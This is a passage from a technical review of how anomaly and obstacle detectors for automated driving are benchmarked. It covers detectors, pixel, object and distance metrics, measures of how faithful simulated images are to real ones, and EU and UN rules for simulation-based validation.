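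That entry dates from November 2022 and is among the newest on the list. A more recent result comes from MUAD, another simulated driving dataset. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library for measuring uncertainty, includes a test of deep ensembles on MUAD. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. The ensembles reached an AUPR of 22% and an FPR95 of 51%. Their networks were small and of an old design, so the figures show how hard simulated data remains for the classic methods, but not how well the best current methods could do.

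### The leading detectors of 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent results are on real photographs, mostly from the two datasets in SegmentMeIfYouCan. RoadAnomaly21 contains photographs of large objects, collected from the web, and RoadObstacle21 contains photographs of small objects on the road.

Much of the progress comes from scoring regions instead of single pixels. Many recent detectors build on Mask2Former, a segmentation network that proposes regions and assigns each a class. RbA, short for "Rejected by All", flags pixels that do not fit any known class. *OoDDINO* (2025) first finds whole objects that look out of place and then picks out their pixels, which removes many stray false alarms. Adding it to the existing detector RPL cut FPR95 on RoadAnomaly21 from 11.7% to 7.8%.

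In *Dual-Stream Adapters for Open-Set Segmentation in Driving Scenes*, Rai, Mancini and colleagues (2025) leave a large pretrained network unchanged and train a smaller add-on with two streams of features, one for known classes and one for everything else. To provide training examples for the second stream, they paste meaningless patches produced by a generative model into Cityscapes images. The final score adds the second stream's map to a version of maximum softmax adapted to regions. Across five benchmarks, the method averaged an AUPR of 84.2% and an FPR95 of 6.8%, against 16.6% and 44.9% for plain maximum softmax.

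| Detector | RoadAnomaly21 AUPR | RoadAnomaly21 FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 AUPR | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 27.9 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| *OoDDINO* with RPL | 87.3 | 7.8 | 94.1 | 0.06 |
| Rai and colleagues | 92.0 | 4.3 | 85.5 | 5.3 |

*LARAD* (2026) reports better results on RoadAnomaly21, with an AUPR of 96.6% and an FPR95 of 2.5%. It combines a DINOv2 backbone with reasoning about scene layout.

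The best results on RoadObstacle21 as of September 2026 belong to Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*. Their method needs no artificial anomalies. It passes the image through two frozen networks from the DINOv3 family, a transformer that is good at recognising what things are and a convolutional network that preserves local detail. For the features $\mathbf{f}$ at each location, a trained model then estimates how likely they would be in ordinary Cityscapes images:

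$$p(\mathbf{f}) = \sum_{y} p(\mathbf{f} \mid y)\, P(y)$$

Here $y$ runs over the 19 known classes and $P(y)$ is the frequency of each class. A low $p(\mathbf{f})$ means the location resembles no known class. The method produces only one score for each block of 16 by 16 pixels, so it averages the scores within segments drawn by SAM3, another pretrained model. SAM3 also finds everything that matches the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and the method gives those areas the lowest anomaly score in the image.

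This last step removes false alarms such as a drawing on the asphalt. It would also suppress a tree that has fallen across the road, because SAM3 would presumably recognise it as vegetation. The benchmark wouldn't penalise the mistake, since a tree is not an anomaly under the Cityscapes rule.

Small differences between such results mean little. RbA's FPR95 on RoadAnomaly21 is 11.6% in *LARAD*, 8.4% in *ClimaOoD* (2025) and 7.2% in the comparison by Rai and colleagues. This 4.4-point spread for one detector is as large as the gap between several detectors in the table. The teams may have used different training runs or different parts of the dataset.

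The tiny error rates on obstacle datasets also depend on which pixels are scored. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that common driving benchmarks ignore pixels outside the road and sidewalk, which conceals false alarms on buildings, trees and sky. StreetHazards scores cover the whole image. An FPR95 of 0.06% on RoadObstacle21 therefore isn't directly comparable to one of 14.9% on StreetHazards, and the gap doesn't show that rendered hazards are harder to detect.

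### AnoVox in voxels and in pixels

Bogdoll and colleagues tested RbA on AnoVox's camera images and REAL, a lidar method, on its laser scans. They trained both on 2,975 simulated frames without anomalies, the same number as in the Cityscapes training set, and scored them on the shared grid of half-metre cubes. Both had an FPR95 of 100%, whereas RbA's had been below 12% on real photographs. RbA's AUPR was 0.7% and its AUROC was 57.3%. REAL's AUPR was 0.14%, and its AUROC of 43.3% was worse than guessing.

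A detector can find most anomalous voxels and still have an FPR95 of 100%. For example, it might give high scores to 90 of 100 anomalous voxels and the lowest possible score to the other ten and to every normal voxel. Catching 95 of the 100 then requires lowering the threshold to that minimum, which flags the entire grid, even though the detector's AUROC is 95%. RbA was far from this good, but it did find some objects, and its FPR95 alone doesn't show this.

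Bogdoll and colleagues attribute the poor results to the stricter definition of an anomaly, the many small objects and frames without anomalies, and the rendering of anomalies and their surroundings together, which means a detector can't exploit differences in image source. REAL also normally trains on scans that include some unknown objects, and it produced no useful uncertainty estimates without them.

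The voxels are another cause. A cow standing sideways 10 metres away covers about 1% of a StreetHazards-sized image, but the side facing the car, roughly 2.4 by 1.5 metres, fills only about 15 of the grid's 5.12 million cubes. Nearby objects therefore take up a much smaller share of the voxels than of the pixels, which makes the imbalance between normal and anomalous far more extreme. The team also scored the detectors directly on the sensor data and found higher results, but the paper gives no figures. Smaller voxels made no significant difference, so the loss of small objects inside large cubes is probably not the main problem.

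The voxel comparison may also put the camera at a disadvantage. Anomalies are visible in 14.8% of AnoVox's camera frames but in 74.8% of its lidar scans, because the lidar covers all directions. The ground truth merges points from every sensor, so it may include objects behind the car that a forward-facing camera can't see. Such objects alone could raise RbA's FPR95 to 100%.

Later results on AnoVox look much better. Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026), in *AD4AD*, tested eight methods, mostly from factory inspection, where a system learns what a flawless product looks like and flags any deviation. These methods need no class labels, and the team trained them on normal camera frames and scored them at the pixel level.

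| Method and backbone | Image AUROC | Pixel AUPR | Per-region overlap | Memory | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA, WideResNet | 96% | 68% | 94% | 148 MB | 195 ms |
| Dinomaly, DeiT-Small | 100% | 66% | 92% | 149 MB | 45 ms |
| Tiny-Dinomaly, DeiT-Tiny | 99% | 66% | 90% | 38 MB | 19 ms |
| PatchCore, WideResNet | 99% | 9% | 63% | 184 MB | 333 ms |

Dinomaly trains a decoder to reproduce a pretrained network's features for normal images and flags the places where the decoder fails. CFA stores features of normal patches and adjusts them so that they cluster tightly. PatchCore also stores features of normal patches, but it ignores where in the picture each patch came from, and Genilotti and colleagues blame this for its weak AUPR. PatchCore could distinguish frames with an anomaly from frames without one almost perfectly but could hardly locate the object. That might be enough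 to alert a driver, but software that has to steer around the object needs its position.

Dinomaly's AUPR of 66% can't be compared directly with RbA's 0.7%, because one figure comes from pixels and the other from voxels. *AD4AD* also has no FPR95 to compare with the earlier 100%. Its data is a small part of AnoVox, 1,850 frames from ten scenes. Since an AnoVox drive lasts 200 frames, this is about ten drives and probably no more than about ten different objects. The paper doesn't say whether the training and test frames came from the same drives. If they did, the detector was tested on streets it had already seen in training. Even with that possible advantage, the methods tended to miss distant and tiny objects, and curved roads sometimes produced wrong anomaly maps.

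### Counting objects instead of pixels

Per-region overlap, one of the measures in *AD4AD*, is the share of each anomalous region that the detector marks, averaged with equal weight for every region. If an image contains a cow of 10,000 pixels and a box of nine, a detector that marks all of the cow and misses the box has a pixel recall above 99.9% but an overlap of 50%.

SegmentMeIfYouCan has a stricter measure that also counts false objects. After applying a threshold, the software groups neighbouring flagged pixels into predicted objects. For each real object $k$, it compares the object's pixels with $\hat{K}$, the predicted objects that touch it:

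$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat{K}|}{|(k \cup \hat{K}) \setminus A|}$$

$A$ contains the pixels of $\hat{K}$ that belong to other real objects, so a prediction that merges two neighbouring boxes doesn't lose marks for the merging. For each predicted object, the software also computes the share of its pixels that are truly anomalous. A real object counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a limit $\tau$, and a predicted object counts as false if its share is at or below $\tau$. The object-level score is then

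$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,\text{found}}{2\,\text{found} + \text{missed} + \text{false}}$$

averaged over values of $\tau$ from 0.25 to 0.75.

Scoring detectors by object instead of by pixel can reverse their ranking. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty* (2025) lists both kinds of score for several simple detectors on RoadObstacle21. Maximum softmax had an FPR95 of 16.6% and an $F_1$ of 6.3%. Entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes, had a worse FPR95 of 26.7% but a better $F_1$ of 9.7%. Neither would be much use in a car, although maximum softmax's FPR95 sounds tolerable for such a simple method.

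An object score gives the same credit for finding a box at six metres, when the car can no longer stop, as at 60. The required overlap is also somewhat arbitrary. If the detector found only a fifth of a ladder, the car might still brake correctly, but the detection would be scored as a miss.

### Distance and time

Researchers can break results down by distance, as those behind *DenseHybrid* (2022) did for one of the detectors that followed MaxLogit. For a moving car, a more useful figure is the distance at first detection: how far away the object is when the detector starts flagging it and continues to do so. A simulator makes this easy to measure because it records the exact distance in every frame. The margin left for stopping is

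$$m = d_{\text{first}} - v\,t_{\text{proc}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

where $t_{\text{proc}}$ is the time the detector takes to process a frame and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is the stopping distance, about 23 metres at 50 km/h. Suppose a detector first flags a box at 30 metres. With the 587 milliseconds that Tian and colleagues measured for their slowest detector, the car travels another eight metres before the result arrives, and $m$ is about −1 metre. With Tiny-Dinomaly's 19 milliseconds, nearly seven metres remain.

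A positive margin means that the car could stop but doesn't guarantee that it would. The planning software may not brake hard until the detector has reported the hazard in several frames, and a wet road lengthens $d_{\text{stop}}$. The car might also swerve and hit something else.

Detection distance is also easy to inflate, because a detector that flags everything gets the longest possible distance. Testers need to report it with the false alarm rate, preferably per hour of driving. At ten frames a second, one false object per thousand frames is 36 an hour, and passengers would not accept that many needless stops.

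Datasets such as CARLA-WildLife also allow tests of tracking, for which a common measure is multiple object tracking accuracy:

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{misses} + \text{false alarms} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{true objects, summed over all frames}}$$

An identity switch occurs when the system loses an object and then treats it as a new one. This matters for a planner that estimates an object's speed from its earlier positions. But MOTA doesn't depend on when the errors occur. Suppose a pallet is in view for 40 frames as the car approaches at 50 km/h. One detector misses it in the ten most distant frames and another in the ten nearest, and both score 75%. The first detector gives the car 14 metres less warning, while the second loses the pallet over the last 14 metres, when the software might release the brake.

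### Harmful and harmless positions

A detector can also try to judge danger directly. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) describes a CARLA dataset that labels each object harmful or harmless according to its position relative to the car, whatever its category. The training data includes vehicles, pedestrians and static objects, and the test adds 11 objects absent from the training data, including a barrel, a hay bale, a cardboard box and a shopping bag. This approach avoids the fire engine problem because the system has to decide only whether an object is in a dangerous place, not whether it is unknown.

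Harmful objects are rare here too. The training set has 12,621 harmful labels and 213,982 harmless ones, so a system that labeled every object harmless would be right 94% of the time. Testers therefore have to report how many harmful objects a system detects, as they do for anomalous pixels.

An object's position at one moment is also an incomplete guide to danger. A deer on the verge is a hazard only once it starts to cross, and a parked car in the next lane only if the planned path enters that lane. Position doesn't show how severe a collision would be either. A shopping bag and a concrete block in the same spot would get the same label, although the car should drive over an empty bag, and braking hard for it could cause a crash with the vehicle behind.

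## What it means for a simulated test result to transfer

A simulated test result transfers if the conclusion drawn from it also holds on real roads. Suppose a detector flags every rendered box at 60 metres in a CARLA test. A car maker wants to know what the detector would do on a motorway, so the result is useful only as far as it transfers. Some conclusions from such tests require much closer agreement between simulation and reality than others.

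### Score, ranking, failures and danger

For the score itself to transfer, a detector with an FPR95 of 5% in simulation would need an FPR95 of about 5% on real roads. This is hard to achieve, and even perfectly realistic images wouldn't guarantee it, because the score also depends on which objects the test contains, how far away they are and how cluttered the background is.

A researcher choosing between detectors needs only the ranking to transfer. If three detectors find 90%, 80% and 70% of the hazards in simulation and 75%, 65% and 55% on real roads, the same detector is best in both settings, even though its simulated score is 15 points too high. Rankings can also fail to transfer. When Tian and colleagues restyled their CARLA videos to look like photographs, a different detector performed best.

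A developer who wants to fix a detector needs it to show the same failures on real and rendered scenes that match in object, distance and lighting. Otherwise the developer may work on a weakness that exists only in the simulator.

Safety engineers care about danger to people, and some failures are much more dangerous than others. A detector might miss different distant boxes in simulation and on the road without any change in danger, as long as it finds every box in time to stop. A test on labelled images can support a conclusion about danger only when combined with evidence about planning and braking.

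### False confidence and false alarms

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulated test can mislead. It can miss a failure that occurs in reality, which creates false confidence, or produce a failure that does not occur in reality, which is a false alarm. This kind of false alarm differs from a detector's, in which the detector mistakes ordinary road for a hazard.

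A simulated aluminium ladder could give false confidence in a detector. If the 3D model has no data on the metal's gloss, the ladder may look pale and matt and be easy to detect against dark asphalt. The same detector might miss a real ladder, which reflects the road and the sky. A simulated strip of tyre could cause a misleading test failure. If it is rendered in flat black without a contact shadow, it may disappear into the simulated road, although a real strip would have a visible shadow and a shiny tread. The developer would then spend time on a fault that is in the asset rather than the detector.

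The two errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose a team tests 100 hazards in matched real and simulated scenes:

| | Found on the real road | Missed on the real road |
|---|---|---|
| Found in simulation | 70 | 10 (false confidence) |
| Missed in simulation | 10 (false alarms) | 10 |

The detection rate is 80% in both the simulated and real settings, so the score transfers. But the simulation revealed only half of the 20 real failures, and half of the simulated failures did not occur in the real setting.

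### Four definitions of fidelity

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, define how closely a single synthetic image has to match reality. They start from a scenario description $sd$, a list of attributes and values such as "mattress in lane: 1, rain: 1". A generator turns the description into a synthetic image $x^s$. The set $RW(sd)$ contains every possible real image that fits the same description, and $f$ is the system under test. The synthetic image is faithful in a given sense if at least one real image $\tilde{x}$ in $RW(sd)$ meets the condition:

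| Fidelity | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Input-value | $D_{\text{in}}(x^s, \tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{in}}$ | The pixels are close |
| Latent-feature | $D_{\text{lf}}(f^l(x^s), f^l(\tilde{x})) \le \varepsilon_{\text{lf}}$ for each chosen layer $l$ | The features inside the network are close |
| Output-value | $D_{\text{out}}(f(x^s), f(\tilde{x})) \le \varepsilon_{\text{out}}$ | The network's outputs are close |
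| Safety-aware | $f(x^s) \equiv_s f(\tilde{x})$ | The outputs agree on everything that matters for safety |

The tester chooses each distance measure $D$ and each tolerance $\varepsilon$. Only input-value fidelity is independent of the system under test. The tester has to measure the other three again for every detector, because an image can be faithful for one network and not for another.

The definitions are lenient because they require only one matching real image. If the detector finds a mattress in a rendered image, that image counts as safety-aware faithful as long as the detector also finds the mattress in one real scene that fits the description, even if it misses the mattress in a hundred others. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions run only in one direction, from the synthetic image to the real world. The definitions therefore protect better against false alarms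 than against false confidence, which is the more dangerous error.

In practice, a tester has only a finite collection of photographs. The nearest one in the collection can't be closer to a synthetic image than the nearest possible photograph, so the measured distance is an upper limit on the true distance, and the image may be more faithful than it appears.

### When close pixels are enough

Cheng and colleagues prove a lemma that connects pixels to outputs. Suppose the system is robust around the synthetic image up to a distance $\varepsilon_r$, so that for every image $x'$

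$$D_{\text{in}}(x^s, x') < \varepsilon_r \;\Rightarrow\; D_{\text{out}}(f(x^s), f(x')) < \varepsilon_{\text{out}}$$

If a matching real image lies within this distance of the synthetic one, the perception model's outputs for the two images must be close. Beyond this distance, the outputs may still be close, but they are not guaranteed to be.

For example, a detector's score for a mattress might stay within 0.05 as long as no pixel changes by more than two of the 255 brightness levels. A rendering that matched a photograph this closely would be guaranteed a score within 0.05 of the photograph's. But rendered streets don't have the same cracks, leaves and clouds as any photograph, so their pixels differ by far more than two levels, and the lemma will rarely apply to a rendered hazard dataset. It is still useful for explaining why a picture that looks real to people may not work like a real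 one for a network. Researchers already know that changes too small for people to see can make networks give different answers.

Close outputs can still lead to different decisions. If the threshold is 0.50, a detector finds a mattress that scores 0.52 in simulation but misses it when it scores 0.48 in a photograph. Similar features inside the network are even weaker evidence that the decisions will match, because later layers can amplify a small difference.

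### A near car and a far car

The safety-aware definition depends on which attributes matter for safety. Cheng and colleagues illustrate it with an emergency braking system that has to detect cars. In their scene it is raining, with one car close ahead and another far away. They rewrite the detector's output in the format of the scenario description, where 1 means present and 0 means absent:

| | Near car | Far car | Rain |
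|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario description | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Detector's output on the real image | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Detector's output on the synthetic image | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The detector doesn't recognise weather, so the value for rain still comes from the description. Only the near car matters for braking. The detector finds it in the synthetic image but misses it in the real one, so the two outputs are not equivalent for safety, and the synthetic result gives false confidence.

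Now suppose the detector had found both cars in the real image and missed only the far one in the synthetic image. The pair would pass despite this difference because the outputs agree on the near car. Applied to rendered hazards, the same comparison would include a box in the lane but not a grand piano on a lawn. It would exclude many of the anomalies in StreetHazards because they are far from the vehicle's path.

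The definition needs a cutoff distance for "near", which depends on speed. A car can delay responding to a box 60 metres away at 50 km/h, but not at 90 km/h, when it needs about 65 metres to stop. Cheng and colleagues point out that the definition also assumes a car will make the same decision if it perceives the same safety-relevant objects.

### Calibrating synthetic images on KITTI

To test the definitions, Cheng and colleagues made synthetic versions of 90 photographs from KITTI, a dataset of real driving around Karlsruhe, keeping the layout of each scene. One set used style transfer to make the photographs look like CARLA images. The other two used ControlNet, which guides an image generator with an outline drawing or a depth map of the original scene. The team ran three standard object detectors on every version and treated any object above a certain size as relevant to safety, assuming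 that smaller ones were too far away to matter.

They then counted the relevant objects that a detector found in only one image of a pair. For example, a detector missed two of six nearby cars in one photograph. In the synthetic version, it found those two but missed another car that it had found in the photograph. This pair adds three inconsistencies to the count. The two cars found only in the synthetic image are cases of false confidence, and the car found only in the photograph is a false alarm.

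The team also tried to reduce the inconsistencies by adjusting the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images. Each could take five values between 0.8 and 1.2 times the original, giving 125 combinations. The table shows the total inconsistencies under the best and worst combinations.

| Detector | CARLA style | Guided by outlines | Guided by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105–123 | 216–231 | 230–240 |
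| Faster R-CNN | 215–244 | 475–512 | 592–610 |
| SSD300 | 105–130 | 107–117 | 240–256 |

For the CARLA-style images, the best settings produced 12% to 19% fewer inconsistencies than the worst. The unadjusted images were one of the 125 combinations, so the improvement over leaving the images alone can be no larger than that. The choice of generator usually mattered much more than the settings. Even in the best case, there was more than one inconsistency per image.

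The best settings also varied by detector. FCOS agreed best on CARLA-style images with contrast and brightness raised by 20%, while SSD300 needed both reduced. Tuning a simulator for one detector and then using it to compare several could therefore favour that detector. Cheng and colleagues chose the best settings and counted the inconsistencies on the same 90 pairs, so some of the gain may be luck. They left a test on new scenes for later work.

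The experiment also used real photographs with CARLA's look rather than scenes rendered by CARLA. The photographs kept real shapes and real traffic, so the counts leave out any errors that come from a simulator's geometry.

Cheng and colleagues made a fourth set by having ChatGPT describe the photographs and DALL-E 3 draw new images from the descriptions. They couldn't control how many cars appeared or where, so they could no longer compare the images car by car. Instead, they compared the share of nearby objects each detector missed.

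### Matching objects one by one

Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, turn the comparison of matched objects into a single number. For each object, they measure how well the detector's box fits the true one, as the area the two boxes share divided by their combined area. If $P_i$ is this value for object $i$, the measure is

$$\text{IPD} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| P_i^{\text{real}} - P_i^{\text{synthetic}} \right|$$

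A low IPD means the detector does well and badly on the same objects in both settings. Chen and Negrut argue that this is a better test of a simulator than similar overall accuracy, because a synthetic dataset can give high accuracy without resembling reality.

A demonstration of the IPD compared NASA photographs of rocks in an artificial lunar landscape with two sets of renderings, which differed in how they calculated the reflection of light from the ground. For a detector trained on the photographs, the IPD was 0.23 with a general-purpose formula from computer graphics and 0.32 with the Hapke formula, which planetary scientists developed for surfaces like the Moon's. The higher IPD means that the more specialised formula gave less faithful images, at least for this detector.

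The IPD between the general-purpose renderings and the photographs rose from 0.23 to 0.38 when Chen and Negrut trained the detector on the renderings instead of the photographs, although the images compared were the same. They consider the measure meaningful only when the detector was trained on images from one of the two sets being compared. The choice of training images matters for StreetHazards because its users normally train on its simulated streets. A comparison with photographs would then measure the network's unfamiliarity with real streets as well as the realism of the hazard.

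Because the formula uses an absolute value, it also doesn't show the direction of the error. A rock whose box fits at 0.7 in simulation and 0.2 in the photograph contributes 0.5, and so does a rock with the values reversed. For hazards, testers would need to report the two directions separately, since a better fit in simulation gives false confidence in the detector, while a worse fit suggests a weakness that doesn't appear in the photograph.

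Pairing photographs with renderings takes work even in a laboratory. Some rocks lay in shadow in the photographs but were visible in the renderings, and the cameras weren't in exactly the same positions. Chen and Negrut's software therefore tried many ways of shifting and stretching one set of rock positions onto the other and kept the alignment with the smallest average distance between them.

Exact pairs of real and simulated images may be impossible to make on a real road. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, point out that tiny differences between two images can change a detector's result, so results may differ by chance even on a nearly perfect pair. They instead compare groups of similar objects, in their case traffic cones. Two cones belong in the same group if the labels around them overlap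 closely enough, which means the cones have similar sizes, positions and neighbours. The method then measures how far the detector's results on the real group would have to shift to match those on the simulated group.

The same method can compare two sets of real images. This gives a baseline, because a detector won't perform identically on two recordings of the same street. If its results differ by 0.10 between two real recordings and by 0.12 between a real and a simulated one, the simulator adds little error. The method also lists the objects with no similar object in the other set, so a tester can see which situations the comparison left out.

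### Similar outputs from different evidence

A detector can give the right answer on both a real image and its rendered counterpart for different reasons. It might detect a real cow by its shape and a rendered cow because its texture is sharper than the road's. The pair would count as faithful because the outputs match, but success on the rendered cow would be weak evidence that the detector can find a real cow in fog, where the shape is hard to see.

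Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, studied this problem in November 2026. To find the evidence behind an output, they search for a small change to the image that would alter the output by a set amount. Starting from the original image $x$, the software adjusts the pixels of a copy $x'$ to minimise

$$\left(s(x') - s_{\text{target}}\right)^2 + w \cdot \text{mean}\,|x' - x| + \lambda\,\text{TV}(x')$$

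Here $s$ summarises the model's output as a single number, such as the steering angle. The first term pushes the output towards the target, the second keeps the changes small, and the third discourages speckled images. After 60 or 80 steps, the software picks the least-changed version whose output moved at least 80% of the way to the target. The output depended most on the pixels that changed most. The team averages these changes over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and compares the grids for the real and the synthetic image. A second measure groups the changes by class, such as road, pole or sky, to show which kinds of evidence became more or less important to the output.

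In one study, researchers used 96 KITTI photographs with matching scenes from Virtual KITTI 2, a rendered copy of some KITTI drives. Ten image generators each produced a synthetic counterpart for every photograph. The researchers tested three fixed models, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines, making 2,880 comparisons in all.

| Model | Average output agreement (1 = perfect) | Correlation of output agreement with evidence difference | Same correlation on 60 new pairs |
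|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | 0.32 | +0.22 | −0.07 |
| Drivable area | 0.45 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | 0.12 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

The correlations were weak, and the one for steering was positive. They would be close to −1 if similar outputs always came from similar evidence. In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons (14.8%), the synthetic image ranked well on appearance and output but badly on evidence. About 13.5% would have done so if the two were unrelated.

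A weak correlation could also mean that the method fails to locate the evidence the steering model uses. Safaei and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the model to follow a small patch in the corner of the image instead of the road. On 60 new frames, they set the patch so that this copy and another that still used the road agreed equally well with the original model. For the copy that followed the patch, the method placed 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance, while for the other models it placed no more than expected by chance. The method can therefore detect a large, deliberate change in what the steering model relies on.

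Its results on ordinary images are less certain. A second method of locating the evidence agreed well with the first for the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). The steering and lane-line measurements are so noisy that they would correlate weakly with almost anything. The drivable-area result is the most convincing, because its correlation with output agreement stayed weak under both methods. The generators were also poor. Three of the ten produced visibly failed images, and the low output agreement in the table means close matches were uncommon.

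Safaei and colleagues recommend treating a large difference in evidence as a reason to inspect a scene or discount its result, but not treating a small one as proof that the simulation is valid. The check takes about a second per image for each model. The study didn't include an anomaly detector, but the same search could find which pixels would have to change for a rendered cow to stop looking anomalous to one. If most of those pixels were where a contact shadow is missing, the detector would be reacting to the rendering.

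### Objects with no real counterpart

All these comparisons need real images of the same situation. For a whale in the lane, $RW(sd)$ isn't empty in principle, since someone could put a whale on a road, but no collection of photographs contains that scene. The tester therefore has no real image to measure the distance to. The rendered whale's fidelity is unknown, and the definitions don't classify it as unfaithful.

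For common debris, a team can make matching real and rendered images. For example, it can buy a mattress, scan it, photograph it on a closed track and render the scan in a copy of the same track. This is practical for a few dozen objects at low speed, but teams need simulation because they can't do this for every object, place and speed.

Another option is to use a less specific description. With a description such as "solid object one metre high, in the lane, 40 metres ahead", a photograph of a crate can be the counterpart of a rendered dinosaur. The safety-aware definition suits this approach because it requires only that the detector find both or miss both. But agreement would support a conclusion about obstacles of that size, not about dinosaurs, and a detector that recognises crates could respond quite differently to the two.

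The remaining option is to measure fidelity on objects that have counterparts and assume it carries over to the rest. Cheng and colleagues call this assumption crucial to any practical use of their method. A tester could partly check it by, for instance, adjusting the simulator with nine paired objects and measuring the inconsistencies on a tenth. If the inconsistencies were much worse on the tenth, the tester would have little reason to trust results for a whale. Success would be reassuring mainly for objects similar to the ten, such as other boxes and furniture. A shiny, thin or transparent object could still fail in a way that none of the ten revealed.

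Inserting a rendered object into a real recording makes the problem smaller, because only the object then lacks a counterpart.

### What regulators require

Regulators face the same question when a manufacturer submits simulated tests as evidence. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, and part of its third annex covers the credibility of virtual tools. In the consolidated version of 24 March 2026 on EUR-Lex, the assessment covers five properties of a simulation: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the system and conditions being tested.

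The regulation sets no numerical limit for the reality gap, so the manufacturer has to choose a tolerance for the difference between simulated and real results and justify it for the purpose of the test. Detection rate is one of the possible measures the regulation lists. If a detector found 92% of obstacles in simulation and 88% on a track, the manufacturer would have to argue that a difference of four percentage points is acceptable. It also has to estimate the uncertainty in the results and, if that uncertainty is large enough, add a safety margin. The regulation doesn't require an object-by-object comparison, so equal detection rates could hide the kind of disagreement shown in the table of 100 hazards.

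The regulation requires the scenarios used to validate a simulation to be sufficient for it to perform the same way outside them. It doesn't explain how to demonstrate this, which is the hardest part for objects without real counterparts. The manufacturer must also keep every version of the software that produced evidence, make random simulations repeatable, and document everything in a "simulation handbook". The authority may check the results with physical tests.

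Approval still includes track tests, such as one where a blocked lane becomes visible only when the vehicle ahead swerves, and one with a small obstacle beyond a ramp in a car park. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking but did not change the part on simulation.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations approved rules that set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating automated vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Draft Regulation 185, which covers countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement, was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and the draft becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

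Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) describe an approach that relies less on fixed pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. A simulated test would be one piece of that evidence. A June proposal for a parallel global regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. UN working groups are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations, but as of late 2026 they had not settled how to grade credibility or set safety margins, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

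ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing in the car is broken, as when a camera system works as designed but doesn't recognise a metal ramp. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers are expected to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and to look for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

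"Unknown" in this standard means unknown to the developers, not absent from a network's training data. A whale in the lane may be new to the network, but it becomes a known scenario once someone decides to render it. Rendered hazard datasets are therefore best suited to examining scenarios that people have already thought of. They can uncover some others if the software combines objects, places and weather at random and the network fails unexpectedly on one of the combinations. But testers can't infer how many failures remain from the number found this way, because nobody knows how often each combination occurs on real roads.

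## What comparisons of simulated and real tests have found

The most direct evidence on whether results from rendered hazard tests hold for real hazards comes from studies that run the same detector on rendered and real obstacles. Other studies compare the rankings of several methods, or use ordinary cars and pedestrians instead of hazards. The studies also differ in their training data. If a model trained on photographs does worse on simulated images than on real ones, the difference comes from the test. Poor results on real images from a model trained on simulated ones are little evidence about simulated testing, because the training may be at fault.

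### One detector on rendered and real obstacles

Maag and colleagues ran the same detector on CARLA-WildLife and on their real videos, Street Obstacle Sequences. The detector is a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes photographs and trained to give uncertain predictions on objects from a general photo collection. It was not trained on CARLA images. Its AUPR was 79.5% on the simulated videos and 85.6% on the real ones, and its FPR95 was 1.38% and 1.26%, respectively.

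The agreement may be closer than these figures suggest. In both datasets, only the road and the objects on it are scored. The objects cover about 0.2% of all pixels in each, but the road covers 33% of the simulated footage and 23% of the real. If all pixels are pooled, a threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous ones gives a precision of about 30% in simulation and 40% on the real videos. If the simulated footage had the same FPR95 as the real videos, 1.26%, its precision would still be 31%. Most of the gap therefore comes from the larger area of road in the simulated frames, not from how the detector handles rendered objects.

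A simple tracking program added to the detector also gave similar results in simulated and real tests. It lost 8 of 62 simulated objects (13%) and 3 of 26 real ones (12%) for more than 80% of the time they were in view.

The results by distance agree less well:

| Distance to the object | AUPR, simulated | AUPR, real |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 m | 54.6 | 82.5 |
| 4–8 m | 71.1 | 57.4 |
| 8–12 m | 55.6 | 45.8 |
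| 12–16 m | 38.7 | 31.6 |
| 16–20 m | 23.2 | 24.3 |
| 20–40 m | 22.2 | No data |
| 40–65 m | 1.7 | No data |

Beyond 4 metres, AUPR falls with distance in both datasets, partly because more distant objects take up a smaller share of the pixels. At the closest range, the detector appears weak in the simulated videos but not in the real ones. From 4 to 16 metres, it did better in simulation. These differences partly cancel out in the overall score.

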